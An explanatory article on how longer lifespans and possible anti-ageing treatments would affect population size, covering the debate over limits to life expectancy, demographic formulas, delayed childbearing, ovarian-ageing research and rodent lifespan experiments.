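S. Jay Olshansky, a longtime critic of such extrapolations, and three colleagues argued against them in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024). They note that much of the last century's rise in life expectancy came from saving the young, which a country can do only once. Preventing one infant death among 100 births adds 0.8 years to life expectancy if the child lives to 80, while preventing one death at age 80 adds only 0.08 years if the person lives to 88.

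Death rates must therefore fall further to add a year of life expectancy than they did when many children died. Olshansky and his colleagues calculated that the required falls had grown. They also found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall between 1990 and 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, together with Hong Kong and the United States. They concluded that survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men unless medicine can markedly slow biological ageing.

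Vaupel's side has little reason to dispute the arithmetic about children, but that arithmetic does not set a limit on life expectancy. Under the Gompertz law, each additional year of life expectancy requires adult death rates to fall by about 8%. If those rates fell by 2.2% every year, life expectancy would keep rising by a quarter of a year per year. The UN's long-run rate of increase requires them to fall by about 1.1% a year. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast death rates among older people will fall. A slowdown since 1990 is evidence about that speed, but it does not prove that there is a limit.

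A few years of data are not enough to settle the question. In Japan, life expectancy fell in 2021 and 2022, recovered in 2023 and barely changed in 2024. In 2025 it rose by 0.25 years for men and 0.2 for women, to 81.35 and 87.33, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Average Life Expectancy Rises in 2025* (2026). The 2025 rise is close to the historical pace, but the five years together look more like stagnation. These official figures are somewhat lower than the UN's for Japan, but they were already lower before the UN's projection began, so the gap is not a forecasting error. Olshansky's own ceiling has held up better than Dublin's. In 1990 he and two co-authors wrote that life expectancy was unlikely to exceed 85 years for men and women together, and Japan is now very close to that level.

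### Following people born in the same year

Vaupel's side argues that evidence of slowing period life expectancy can mislead. Epidemics and wars in the early 20th century sharply but temporarily lowered period life expectancy, yet the people born at the time still lived longer than those born before them. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) addressed this objection in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* by working with cohorts throughout.

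The study covered 23 rich countries with low mortality. Women born in 1938 were the last cohort whose deaths the researchers could observe almost completely, with everyone aged 85 and over in one group. Between the 1900 and 1938 cohorts, the highest life expectancy among these countries rose by 0.46 years per birth year. This is a cohort measure, so it is not comparable with Oeppen and Vaupel's figure of a quarter of a year. If that 0.46-year pace continued, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

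Andrade and colleagues used six methods to forecast the missing death rates for the cohorts born from 1939 to 2000. Four methods project death rates by calendar year: Lee–Carter, the UN's 2024 projection, a method that smooths rates across ages and years (CP-splines), and one that forecasts how deaths are distributed across ages (compositional analysis). From these projections, the researchers took the rates that applied to each cohort as it aged. The other two methods, linear Lee–Carter and C-STAD, model cohorts directly, with C-STAD shifting and stretching the distribution of ages at death.

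| Gain in years per birth year | Record country | Reduction | Median country | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend of the 1900–1938 cohorts | 0.46 | | 0.48 | |
| CP-splines | 0.29 | 37% | 0.23 | 52% |
| C-STAD | 0.28 | 39% | 0.27 | 44% |
| Lee–Carter | 0.27 | 41% | 0.22 | 54% |
| Compositional analysis | 0.24 | 48% | 0.27 | 44% |
| UN, 2024 | 0.23 | 50% | 0.20 | 58% |
| Linear Lee–Carter | 0.22 | 52% | 0.23 | 52% |

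All six methods forecast slower gains, and in none of them does any cohort born by 2000 reach a life expectancy of 100. Their agreement is less impressive than it looks, since all of them extrapolate from much the same death records and could share a bias. Andrade and colleagues tested for this by using five of the methods to forecast the 1919–1938 cohorts, whose lifespans they already knew. (They could not test the UN's method this way.)

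For the record country, Lee–Carter was off by 2.37 years on average in this test. Its forecasts for the next 20 cohorts fell 3.01 years short of the old trend, so an error of the same size could explain most of the apparent slowdown. CP-splines was the most accurate method, off by only 0.36 years. Its forecasts also showed a slowdown, although their shortfall of 2.75 years was the smallest of the six methods.

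The study's best evidence does not depend on forecasts. In Switzerland, the average gain in life expectancy falls from 0.52 years per birth year in the older cohorts to 0.20 in the younger ones. Slower progress in reducing deaths before age five accounts for 54% of the difference, and before age 20 for 70%. Everyone in the study is already past those ages, so no future treatment can change their cohorts' death rates in childhood and adolescence.

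When Andrade and colleagues assumed that death rates would fall twice as fast as forecast, the Swiss gain rose only to 0.32 years. They conclude that even substantial new progress is unlikely to reverse the slowdown for people alive today.

The same figures partly support Vaupel's side. Improvements above age 60 added 0.11 years of life expectancy per birth year in the older Swiss cohorts and are forecast to add 0.09 in the younger ones, so progress at those ages hardly slows. Most of the slowdown comes from childhood, where there was little left to gain. The study is consistent with death rates in old age continuing to fall at their past pace, but not with average lifespans soon reaching 100.

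Other researchers still defend the faster trend. Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis did so using cohort data in *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy* (2024). In *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity* (2021), Vaupel and two colleagues wrote that most children born in this millennium would reach 100 if progress kept its current pace. They also cautioned that lifespans might instead barely increase, or might rise much faster than before.

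### Treatments that slow ageing

Both sides extrapolate from a world in which no treatment has slowed human ageing. Olshansky's conclusion makes an explicit exception for such a treatment, and in 2009 he helped produce projections for the United States that included slowed ageing. Andrade and colleagues likewise say that their results are not evidence for or against a biological limit, and that medical advances could significantly delay the onset of ageing. The doubled rate of progress they tested would add about seven years to the lives of Swiss women born in 2000, and they did not test the effect of a treatment that added more.

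The dispute still affects how much such a treatment would add to the UN's figures. Suppose Olshansky is right about ordinary medicine and Japan's life expectancy would otherwise stall at 88. A treatment that added ten years would then bring it to 98 in 2100, only 3.6 years above the UN's projection, because most of its effect would replace gains the UN already assumes. If life expectancy for both sexes instead rose by three months a year, Japan would reach 103.6 by 2100, more than nine years above the UN's projection, without any treatment for ageing.

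## How a longer life changes the size of a population

Extra years of life add people to a population, and how many they add depends on the number of births. The simplest case is a population of constant size, with the same births and death rates every year and no migration. Its 40-year-olds are the survivors of the births 40 years ago. Their number is B × l(40), where B is the number of births per year and l(40) is here the share of newborns who reach 40. Adding up all ages gives B times the sum of these shares, and that sum is the life expectancy, e. The total population is therefore:

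N = B × e

Cohen (2008), in *Constant global population with demographic heterogeneity*, applies the same mathematics to an honorific society that elects a fixed number of members each year. If the society elects 10 people a year who live another 20 years on average, it ends up with 200 members.

The world is not in this state. It had about 135 million births in 2022, according to *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024). Multiplying that by a life expectancy of 73.3 years gives 9.9 billion people, but the actual population was about 8 billion. It was smaller because today's older people come from years with fewer births and higher death rates. The formula gives the size that a population would eventually reach if births and life expectancy stayed at their current levels. According to *Human population growth and the demographic transition*, a population reaches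 that steady size only after fertility settles at replacement, death rates stop falling and population momentum runs out.

Life expectancy also differs between countries, so the calculated population depends on how life expectancy is averaged. Cohen imagines two countries with equal numbers of births and life expectancies of 100 and 10 years. For every two births a year, this world has 110 people. Averaging over newborns gives 55 years and the correct total. Averaging over everyone alive gives 91.8 years, because most people live in the long-lived country, and a total of 184 people. Cohen proves that weighting by population always overstates the total unless all countries have the same life expectancy. In practice the error would be small, about 3.5% for two countries with equal births and life expectancies of 65 and 95 years, which is roughly the range the UN expects in 2100.

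If births stay the same, an x% rise in life expectancy (e) eventually makes the population (N) x% larger. Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, use this rule to argue for more research on ageing. They consider a treatment that delays age-related decline by 20 years and raises life expectancy from 80 to 100. In their illustration, a population has the same number of people at every age up to 80 and nobody older. The treatment adds that same number at each of the next 20 ages, so the population grows by 25%. The result doesn't require people to be spread evenly across ages, because N = B × e, where B is annual births, holds for any pattern of deaths by age.

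With 100 million births a year, ten more years of life add a billion people, whether life expectancy starts at 60 or at 90. The population grows by 17% in the first case and 11% in the second.

### The first decades after a treatment

Suppose a treatment delays every death by d years from a certain date on. Someone who would have died in 2060 instead dies in 2060 + d, and adds to the population only between those years. The extra people alive at any time are therefore those who would have died in the preceding d years, or since the treatment arrived if that was less than d years ago.

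Suppose, in round numbers, that 60 million people would have died in the first year, 61 million in the second, and so on, and that the treatment delays each death by ten years. The population is then larger by 60 million after one year, 310 million after five and 645 million after ten. From then on, people whose ten extra years have ended die as others begin theirs, so the number of extra people grows only because the number of deaths to delay grows. After 60 years there are 1.15 billion extra people, the number who would have died in years 51 to 60 without the treatment. In a population of constant size, deaths equal births, so delaying each death by d years adds d × B people, as N = B × e implies.

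This calculation gives a person about to die the same ten extra years as a newborn. A treatment that slowed ageing would add fewer years to the lives of old people, because they have less ageing left to slow. If it lengthened everyone's remaining life by a quarter, a newborn with 80 years ahead would gain 20 years, a 40-year-old with 40 years left would gain 10, and an 80-year-old with 8 years left would gain 2.

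The difference matters a great deal in the first century. The table shows how many billions of people each kind of treatment adds to Kuruc and Manley's evenly spread population, scaled to 8 billion people and 100 million births a year.

| Years after treatment begins | Every death delayed by 20 years | Remaining life stretched by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
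| 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both treatments end with a population of 10 billion, but stretching takes a century to reach it, because only people treated from birth gain the full 20 years. If stretching began in 2050, half of its effect would come after 2100.

The world's age structure slows the effect further. Kuruc and Manley point out that in 2050 fewer people will be in their 70s and 80s than in middle age, partly because births peaked in the 2010s. They expect a treatment introduced in 2050 to have its full effect only after the largest generations reach the end of their extended lives, just after 2100.

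A simulation supports the 25% figure. For *Towards Longer Lives*, a study of drugs that might imitate the effects of a low-calorie diet, Wareham (2012) worked with Fridolin Gross on a program that simulates 10,000 ageing organisms. They die according to the Gompertz law and have one offspring each on average, which is replacement level in a model without sexes. When Wareham slowed their ageing so that life expectancy rose from 80 to 100 years, the population grew to roughly 12,500 and then levelled off. Everyone in the model receives the treatment, so Wareham expects slower and smaller growth in reality.

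Wareham also writes that fewer people would be born in a given period, even if everyone had as many children as before. That can be true for a while if slower ageing also delays childbearing. But a constant population of 10,000 people who live for 80 years has 125 births a year, and so does one of 12,500 people who live for 100. Births stay lower only if the population cannot grow. If it remained at 10,000 while life expectancy rose to 100, there could be only 100 births a year.

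### Size and growth rate

In a population whose fertility is not exactly at replacement, longer life among older people raises the total but leaves the long-run growth rate almost unchanged. *Stable population model* gives that rate as:

r ≈ ln(NRR) / T

T is the length of a generation, about 30 years. NRR is the net reproduction rate, the average number of daughters a newborn girl will have, allowing for the chance that she may die before the end of her childbearing years. It is roughly the product of the total fertility rate, the share of babies who are girls, and a girl's chance of surviving to the average age of motherhood.

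If women have 1.75 children each, 48.8% of those children are girls, and 98% of girls survive to motherhood, the net reproduction rate is 0.84. The population shrinks by about 0.6% a year and halves every 117 years. If every girl survived to motherhood, it would halve every 131 years. Whether mothers die at 80 or at 120 does not change these rates, because the formula doesn't include deaths after childbearing.

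The x% rule needs a correction in such a population. If everyone lives to 80 and births fall by 0.6% a year, lengthening life to 100 eventually raises the population by a third instead of a quarter, because the additional old people belong to larger generations. In a population growing by 1% a year, the additional old people belong to smaller generations, so the gain is only 15%. The increase of a third only postpones the decline. The population still ends up shrinking by 0.6% a year, and it reaches any given size about 48 years later than it otherwise would.

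Spears and colleagues found the same in full projections for the centuries after 2100. They projected the population with life expectancy rising to 100 years everywhere, then with 120, and the long-run decline was very similar. In their scenario with 1.2 children per woman, the population halves from 1 billion to 500 million in the 40 years after 2340, compared with 39 years using the formula above.

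Saving children has a different effect, because they grow up and have children of their own. In Sweden, 67% of newborns reached age 30 in 1870. By the 1960s, 95% did, according to the demographer Coale in *How a Population Ages or Grows Younger*. At constant fertility, that change would multiply the net reproduction rate by 1.42 and add about 1.2 percentage points to the annual growth rate. Saving the remaining 5% would add less than 0.2 points.

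Coale also found that falling death rates had made the American population younger than it would otherwise have been, even though life expectancy had risen from about 45 years in 1900 to about 70. Most of the people saved were young, and they went on to have children. Once nearly everyone survives to 30, Coale noted, further falls in death rates make the population older, as a treatment for ageing would.

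A small difference in the growth rate, if it lasts long enough, matters more than a large difference in lifespan. Coale calculated that the world's population had multiplied by about 12 since the time of Julius Caesar, with an average growth rate of only about 0.1% a year. With 38 births per 1,000 people each year instead of an assumed 40, the population would have shrunk to a twelfth of its original size, a 144-fold difference after 2,000 years.

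Over a few decades, lower death rates can raise a country's population more than higher fertility does. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* (Gietel-Basten, Pothisiri and Scherbov, 2025) compares two hypothetical changes to the UN's projections up to 2050. In one, a country's death rates fall at once to Japan's, and in the other, its fertility rises at once to replacement level. In at least 28 countries and territories, Japan's death rates kept the population higher than replacement fertility did. Russia's population, without migration, would fall from 145 million in 2021 to 130 million in 2050. It would be 140 million with replacement fertility and 149 million with Japan's death rates.

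This is consistent with the growth-rate formula, because by 2050 the oldest of the additional children would be in their late twenties, and most would not yet have had children. Their descendants would keep adding to the total after that, while the gain from lower death rates would level off. The result also depends on how many early deaths a country has left to prevent. In Italy, where life expectancy is already close to Japan's, Japanese death rates would add only 0.6 million people by 2050, while replacement fertility would add 5.5 million.

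### If people did not age

The extreme case is stopping ageing altogether. People would still die from accidents, infections and violence, but their risk of death would not rise with age. If the death rate is a constant m, the share of newborns who reach age x is exp(−mx) and life expectancy is 1/m. At one death per 1,000 people a year, the risk of a 40-year-old in the earlier Gompertz example, life expectancy is 1,000 years. Half of all people die before age 693, and one in ten lives past 2,300.

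Each year B people are then born and a thousandth of the population dies. The table again starts with 8 billion people and 100 million births a year. People still have children at about 30, and births change smoothly at the rate implied by the number of children per woman. The figures are in billions.

| Years without ageing | 1.75 children per woman | Replacement, 2.1 | 2.5 children per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
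| 100 | 14.3 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| 500 | 15.9 | 44.2 | 291 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 66.2 | 6,160 |

At replacement fertility, births stay at 100 million a year, and the population grows until deaths reach the same number. By N = B × e, that happens at 100 billion people. The population grows almost linearly at first, then more slowly over the centuries. Kuruc and Manley describe population growth without ageing as "linear and relatively slow", provided that fertility stops falling. It is slow compared with exponential growth, but the population in this example gains 92 million people in the first year, about one and a half times the average annual growth that the UN expects over the next three decades.

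When fertility is above replacement, the population grows exponentially, as it would if people still died at 80. At about 2.5 children per woman, each generation is a fifth larger than the last, and the population grows by about 0.6% a year in the long run, with or without ageing. Stopping ageing makes this population only about 2.2 times as large as it would otherwise be at the same date, because most people in a growing population are young anyway. At replacement fertility, stopping ageing eventually makes the population 12.5 times as large.

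Below replacement, the total stays finite even if nobody ever dies. Let G be the size of one generation and q the size of each generation relative to the one before. All generations together then add up to a geometric series:

G + Gq + Gq² + Gq³ + … = G / (1 − q)

The sum is finite whenever q is less than 1. In the example, 3 billion people are under 30, and at 1.75 children per woman, q is five-sixths. They have 2.5 billion children, 2.1 billion grandchildren, 1.7 billion great-grandchildren and so on, for a total of 15 billion descendants. Adding the 8 billion people alive at the start gives 23 billion, which the population could never exceed. With one death per 1,000 people a year, the population peaks at about 17 billion after nearly 300 years.

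In this case, longer life does change the long-run rate of decline. The number of births falls by 0.6% a year, but only 0.1% of the people already born die each year, so after some centuries the population consists mostly of very old people and shrinks by about 0.1% a year.

All of this assumes that people who live for 1,000 years have no more children than people do now. The economic model in *Population aging and endogenous economic growth* instead assumes that people of every age have children at the same annual rate. The population then grows at the birth rate minus the death rate, so any fall in the death rate speeds up growth permanently. Someone who has a child every 50 years would have 20 children in an average life of 1,000 years. The effect of stopping ageing on the growth rate therefore depends on whether childbearing still ends at about the age it does today.

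### Lives of 120, 150 and 1,000 years

The philosopher John Davis and the demographer Shahin Davoudpour developed a formula for projecting populations with longer lives. *Life Extension and Overpopulation* (Davis, 2023) reports that a life expectancy of 120 years would not significantly increase the population at the fertility rates of rich countries. Stopping ageing, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,000 years, could cause severe overpopulation even at very low fertility.

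The arithmetic above supports the result for 120 years if the comparison is with today's population. Suppose women have 1.5 children each and everyone would otherwise die at 80. If the treatment stretches remaining life by half, the population rises from 8 billion to a peak of 8.6 billion after 36 years. If it delays every death by 40 years from the first day, the population peaks at 11.2 billion after 40 years. After a century, the population is 7.3 billion in the first case and 8.0 billion in the second, compared with 4.2 billion without the treatment. The treatment therefore nearly doubles the population at that date but leaves it close to its present size.

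In Orbiter's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*, Davis applies an earlier version of the formula to a billion people who live for 150 years on average and have 1.5 children per woman. Their number triples in 125 years and then stays at 3 billion "indefinitely". This result is harder to accept, because by N = B × e, a constant population of 3 billion with a life expectancy of 150 needs 20 million births every year. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is 29% smaller than the last, so the number of births cannot stay constant.

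The population can triple if the first billion people are all young and about to have children. With a new generation every 25 years, the generations alive after 125 years number 1, 0.71, 0.51, 0.36, 0.26 and 0.19 billion, for a total of 3.0 billion. When the oldest generation dies at 150, the total falls to 2.2 billion and keeps falling. If the first billion were instead spread evenly across ages 0 to 80, the population would peak at only 1.6 billion, even if the treatment delayed every death by 70 years from the start.

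The result for 1,000 years depends on the starting ages in the same way, and on what counts as severe. If 8 billion people are spread evenly up to age 80 and ageing stops, the population at 1.5 children per woman peaks at 13.6 billion after about 180 years. At one child per woman, it peaks at 10.7 billion after about 90 years, a rise of one third. Davis uses a rise of one third as an example of a tolerable limit, and calculates that people living for 150 years could have only half a child per woman and stay within it. A starting population made up entirely of future parents would explain why his limit on births is so much stricter.

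## Whether people would have children later, or have more of them

The rule N = B × e gives the effect of longer life on population size if annual births stay the same. But people who expected to live to 100 might have their children later, which would reduce the number of births per year. If ovaries also aged more slowly, some women might have more children.

### Stretching the whole life cycle

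In *Longer life and population growth* (1999), Joshua Goldstein and Wilhelm Schlag found that if people postpone childbearing in the same proportion as their lives lengthen, the population does not grow.

The earlier population of 8 billion has 100 million births a year, a life expectancy of 80 and an average age at childbirth of 30. A generation, meaning everyone born over 30 years, is therefore 3 billion people. At replacement fertility the next generation is also 3 billion, however long people wait to have children. If life expectancy and the average age at childbirth both rose by a quarter, to 100 and 37.5, the same 3 billion births would be spread over 37.5 years, or 80 million a year. With a life expectancy of 100, that again gives a population of 8 billion.

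In general, if T is the average age at childbirth and a prime marks the new values, the long-run change in population is:

N′/N = (e′/e) × (T/T′)

The fall in annual births is permanent, even though each woman still has as many children as before. The table shows the long-run result for different ages of childbearing if life expectancy is 100 years.

| Average age at childbirth | Births per year | Population |
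|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 million | 10.0 billion |
| 33 | 91 million | 9.1 billion |
| 37.5 | 80 million | 8.0 billion |
| 40 | 75 million | 7.5 billion |

The path to that result depends on how fast people postpone having children. In the European Union around 2000, the average age at childbirth was rising by about 0.2 years per calendar year (Goldstein, Lutz and Scherbov 2003, *Long-Term Population Decline in Europe*). At that pace, the move from 30 to 37.5 takes 37.5 years. Births drop immediately to 80 million a year, because the age of motherhood rises by a fifth of a year each year and only four-fifths of one birth year's women reach it in that time. If the treatment lengthens everyone's remaining life by a quarter, the population stays at 8 billion throughout. If it immediately delays every death by 20 years, the population climbs to 9.6 billion after 20 years and takes another 80 years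 to fall back to 8 billion.

The model assumes that people would postpone having children in exact proportion to the increase in life expectancy, but the historical record gives little support for that. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why innovations in fertility care could further delay childbearing*, the average age of first-time mothers in the United States rose from 21.4 in 1970 to 27.5 in 2023, an increase of 29%. American life expectancy rose only about 12% between 1960 and 2023, from 70 to 78.4 years, according to figures from the Economic Strategy Group (2026), an American policy forum. Women were evidently postponing for reasons other than longer life, and nobody knows how much further they would postpone because of longer life.

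The model's results also depend on women being able to have children later. Stretching every age by a quarter moves a birth from age 44 to 55 and menopause from about 51 to 64. If a treatment lengthened life without slowing ovarian ageing, women who waited that long would have fewer children, and the population would be smaller than in the model.

### Delay in a shrinking population

Goldstein and Schlag's result is simplest at replacement fertility, but the main projections expect fertility below that level for most of the century. Caswell (2026), in *Delayed reproduction has unexpected effects on population growth and structure*, shows in detail that delaying births also slows the decline of a shrinking population. In a growing population, as demographers have long held, later births slow growth instead. Dublin and Lotka calculated in 1925 that a five-year delay would cut long-run American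 growth from 0.55% to 0.36% a year, and China's "later, longer, fewer" campaign of the 1970s relied on the same effect.

This follows from the growth-rate formula, r ≈ ln(NRR)/T. For a given net reproduction rate (NRR), a longer generation (T) makes a population grow or shrink more slowly. Another way to see why the decline slows is that a shrinking population has more women of 40 than of 30, so the same birth rate produces more children at 40 than at 30.

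Caswell tested the effect of later births using Japanese birth and death rates from 1947 to 2019. Over that period, fertility fell from 4.6 to 1.3 children per woman, and the long-run growth implied by each year's rates fell from 2.0% to −1.3% a year. The calculation delayed births by varying amounts, three years on average, and kept the total fertility rate fixed. The delay reduced growth and made the population older at 1947 rates, but raised growth and made the population younger at 2019 rates. The effect is small. With generations of about 31 years, the formula implies that a three-year delay would slow Japan's decline from 1.3% to about 1.2% a year. In a model that tracked how many children each woman already had, the effect of delay in Slovakia also changed sign when the country's long-run growth turned negative in 1989.

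These are long-run results, and Caswell leaves the effects during the transition to further research. Those are the ones that matter most for 2100, since births go missing while women are postponing them. Goldstein and colleagues had put the two effects together in 2003, along with a third, the tendency of people who start later to have fewer children:

births with delay / births without = tempo effect × generation-length effect × quantum effect

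The tempo effect is the one-time loss of births from the stretching model. The generation-length effect is the slower decline that Caswell describes, and it builds up over time. Demographers call the number of children people have over their lives "quantum".

For western Europe, Goldstein and colleagues assumed that each generation was 10% smaller than the last and that the average age at childbirth rose from 29 to 33. The delay cuts births by 1 − 29/33, or about 12% (the tempo effect). Longer generations also slow the annual decline from 0.36% to 0.32%, but this slower decline takes about 250 years to make up the loss. Similarly, in a simulation of the 15 countries then in the EU, 20 more years of postponement made the population smaller for two centuries, and it overtook the population without the extra postponement only after 2300.

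With 1.75 children per woman and births delayed from age 30 to 37.5, the same reasoning gives about two centuries. Caswell and the stretching model are therefore compatible, since Caswell describes the eventual rate of change and the stretching model describes the level from which it starts. Later births would still mean fewer people in 2100.

The quantum effect, a fall in the number of children people have, could outweigh both. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study of identical twins which found that each year of delay lowers that number by about 3%. If so, four years of delay would nearly double the rate of decline, from 0.36% to 0.68% a year. Early postponement reduced the number of children less. Neels and Beaujouan (2024) explain in *When Tempo Meets Quantum* that women who delayed a first birth at that stage still had many years left in which their chance of having one was high. Further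 delay leaves fewer of those years, unless the fertile years lengthen too.

### What slower ovarian ageing could add

According to UCSF Magazine's *The End of Infertility Is in Sight*, the ovaries stop working at about age 51 on average, and the quality of a woman's eggs declines well before that, for reasons that are poorly understood. In Columbia University's *Studying Ovaries to Understand How We All Age* (2024), the geneticist Yousin Suh says old age begins in the ovary at about 35. Suh's group compared the ovaries of women in their 20s with those of women in their 40s and 50s, and found the same molecular signs of ageing that appear in the brain, heart or kidneys when people are in their 60s. A drug that slows ageing in general might therefore slow it in the ovaries. It could affect births only if women took it in their 20s or 30s, so a treatment that people began at 60 would lengthen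 lives without adding births.

Even young eggs would not remove the age limit entirely, because the lining of the uterus also seems to age. The Persistent reports research on women who used donor eggs, presented to the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology. Women aged 49 and over were nearly 15 percentage points less likely to become pregnant than those aged 35–40, and almost 38% of their pregnancies ended in miscarriage, compared with 24% in the younger group.

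The Silver Linings simulation estimates the effects of such treatments in the United States. Raiany Romanni-Klein spent two years developing it with economists from Harvard and elsewhere, according to the American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR). To represent slower ageing, the model shifts the rates at which people die, work and have children to later ages. With a one-year shift, for example, a 41-year-old has the rates of a 40-year-old. Users can change the size of the shift and the year it begins.

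The simulation's standard case for ovarian ageing is a delay of one year. It caps the resulting rise in births at a level its makers consider realistic given experience with fertility treatment, and birth rates rise by about 1%. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, so this would mean roughly 36,000 more each year. If the increase lasted, the additional children would have children too, and after 75 years the population would be about 1.5% larger than it would otherwise have been. But the 1% is an assumption of the model, so the simulation cannot show that slower ovarian ageing would raise births by that much.

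Slowing the ageing of the whole body by one year has a larger effect by mid-century. Fitt Insider (2026), a trade newsletter, reports the simulation's estimate as 1.72 million American lives saved by 2050, about 0.5% of the present US population. "Saved" here means that people die later. The figure is plausible because about 3 million Americans die each year, so delaying every death by a year would add about 3 million people, and only half the population is assumed to benefit in the simulation.

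### Trials of drugs for the ovaries

As of October 2026, no approved treatment slows ovarian ageing (Cassella, 2026, *One Habit May Delay Ovarian Aging*). The best-known candidate is rapamycin, which doctors already use to prevent the rejection of transplanted kidneys. Women are born with a fixed stock of follicles, the small sacs that contain immature eggs, and each month some follicles start to develop and are lost. Rapamycin blocks a protein complex that prompts follicles to start developing. *Reproductive Longevity*, a January 2026 review, reports that the drug has kept animals' ovaries working for longer.

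Suh's VIBRANT trial is testing rapamycin in women. Tundra Space's *Effect of Rapamycin in Ovarian Aging*, a registry entry last updated in December 2025, lists 50 participants aged 35 to 45, a placebo group and a completion date of September 2026. According to a description of the trial that the user Mij posted on a patients' forum, half the women took rapamycin weekly for three months, and researchers followed everyone for nine months. The women tolerated the drug well, with no significant adverse events, and a second trial will enrol about 200.

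These results concern safety. Nine months is far too short to show whether rapamycin delays menopause, and a trial of 50 people could not detect a modest change in births. Suh hopes mainly that delaying ovarian ageing will improve women's health, because women whose ovaries age early are more likely to develop heart disease and dementia and to die sooner. If it did, it might add to the population by postponing deaths, even if it added no births.

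Another treatment is platelet-rich plasma, a concentrate made from a woman's own blood, which some clinics inject into her ovaries. Early studies without control groups reported better hormone levels and more visible follicles, but controlled trials have been disappointing. *Platelet-rich plasma in reproductive medicine*, a 2026 review, describes one that yielded more mature eggs but no consistent improvement in embryos or pregnancies, and another that found no meaningful benefit. These results are a reason for caution about rapamycin too, since preserving follicles does not guarantee healthy eggs. Researchers have extended fertility in mice by blocking a protein to keep ovarian tissue soft (Cockerill 2026, *Blocking One Protein Kept Aging Ovaries 'Soft' in Mice, Extending Fertility*), but that is still a long way from a treatment for women.

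### Whether biology is what holds fertility down

Slower ovarian ageing can raise births substantially only if many women want more children than their bodies allow. Most of the evidence suggests that this biological limit is not the main reason fertility is low. Japan's fertility fell by more than two-thirds between 1947 and 2019, and women's ovaries cannot have changed much in that time. According to the Economic Strategy Group, the total fertility rate in the United States fell from 2.12 in 2007 to 1.63 in 2024, which is also much too fast for a biological change. Economists at the White House (2024) attributed smaller families and childlessness to slow social, political and economic changes.

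Biology does matter for women who start late. American women now have their first child 6.1 years later than in 1970. As a rough estimate, if each year of delay reduces births by 3%, this later start would have reduced them by about 17%. Recovering all those births would raise the present fertility rate from 1.63 to about 1.96 births per woman, which is still below replacement. This is probably an overestimate, because delay reduces births less at younger ages and some women who start late want smaller families.

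Preference is harder to separate from cost. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, reports that France spends 3.5–4% of its GDP on family benefits, for an estimated gain of 0.1 to 0.2 births per woman. This suggests that money has a limited effect, although benefits cover only part of the cost of raising a child. The gain is still six to twelve times the 0.016 births per woman that a 1% increase would add in the United States.

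All of this evidence comes from people with ordinary lifespans and menopause at the usual age. No study has observed what women do when they have ten more fertile years, and surveys of how many children women want now may predict it poorly. They might have another child, or the same number later. The Washington Examiner reports the view that better fertility care could encourage further delay. If a treatment raised the number of children per woman by 1% but led women to wait one year longer, annual births would first fall by about 3%, and at replacement fertility they would take about a century to recover.

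## What lifespan experiments in mice and rats have measured

The effect of a treatment for ageing on population size depends on how many years it adds, and nobody has measured that in people. The best experimental evidence comes from mice and rats. They usually live only two to three years, so researchers can follow large groups until the last animal dies.

### How a lifespan experiment works

Researchers randomly split animals of the same age into groups, treat one group and record the age at which each animal dies. They use these ages to draw a survival curve, which shows the share of a group still alive at each age. Median lifespan is the age at which the curve falls to 50%. The age by which 90% have died is a better measure of late survival than the age of the oldest animal, which depends heavily on luck and group size.

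Suppose ten untreated mice die at 450, 600, 700, 760, 800, 840, 880, 920, 980 and 1,050 days. The median is 820 days, halfway between the fifth and sixth deaths, and 90% are dead by day 980. A drug that lengthened every life by 10% would raise those figures to 902 and 1,078 days. A drug that gave 100 extra days to the five shortest-lived mice and nothing to the others would raise the median to 870 but leave the 90% figure at 980. This suggests that the second drug prevents some cause of early death and does not slow ageing. But population size depends on average lifespan, which the first drug would raise by 80 days and the second by 50.

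The model for lifespan experiments in rodents is the Interventions Testing Program (ITP), which the US National Institute on Aging funds. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) describes its design. Three laboratories, in Maine, Michigan and Texas, run each experiment in parallel, using both male and female mice. The groups are large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, even if one laboratory produces no data that year. The ITP publishes every result, including failures.

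It also uses genetically mixed mice, descended from four inbred strains. Mice of a single inbred strain are almost identical, so a drug may seem to slow ageing when it only counteracts a disease that strain is prone to. *A Standardized Protocol for Mouse Longevity Studies in Preclinical Drug Development* also shows that median lifespan varies by strain, from 251 days for females of one to 964 days for females of another.

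Small groups of animals can differ widely in average lifespan by chance. If individual lifespans typically differ from the average by 200 days, the averages of two identically treated groups of five mice will typically differ by about 125 days. With 40 mice in each group, the difference falls to about 45 days, and with 100 to about 28. But large experiments are expensive. Austad and colleagues estimate that a full lifespan study in mice costs $100,000 to $300,000 and takes three to four years, which helps explain why few laboratories repeat each other's work.

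### Eating less

Researchers discovered in 1935 that rodents live longer on about 30% less food than they would choose to eat. Since then, calorie restriction has lengthened life in many strains of mice and rats and in both sexes. Diets low in certain amino acids, such as methionine, also extend lifespan, even when calorie intake is normal.

*Dietary restriction impacts health and lifespan of genetically diverse mice* (Di Francesco, Deighan, Litichevskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest recent test. The researchers divided 960 genetically diverse female mice into five groups of 192 at six months of age. One group had unlimited food, two fasted for one or two days a week, and two received 20% or 40% less food than normal. According to Nature Asia, all four restricted diets lengthened life, and stricter diets did so more.

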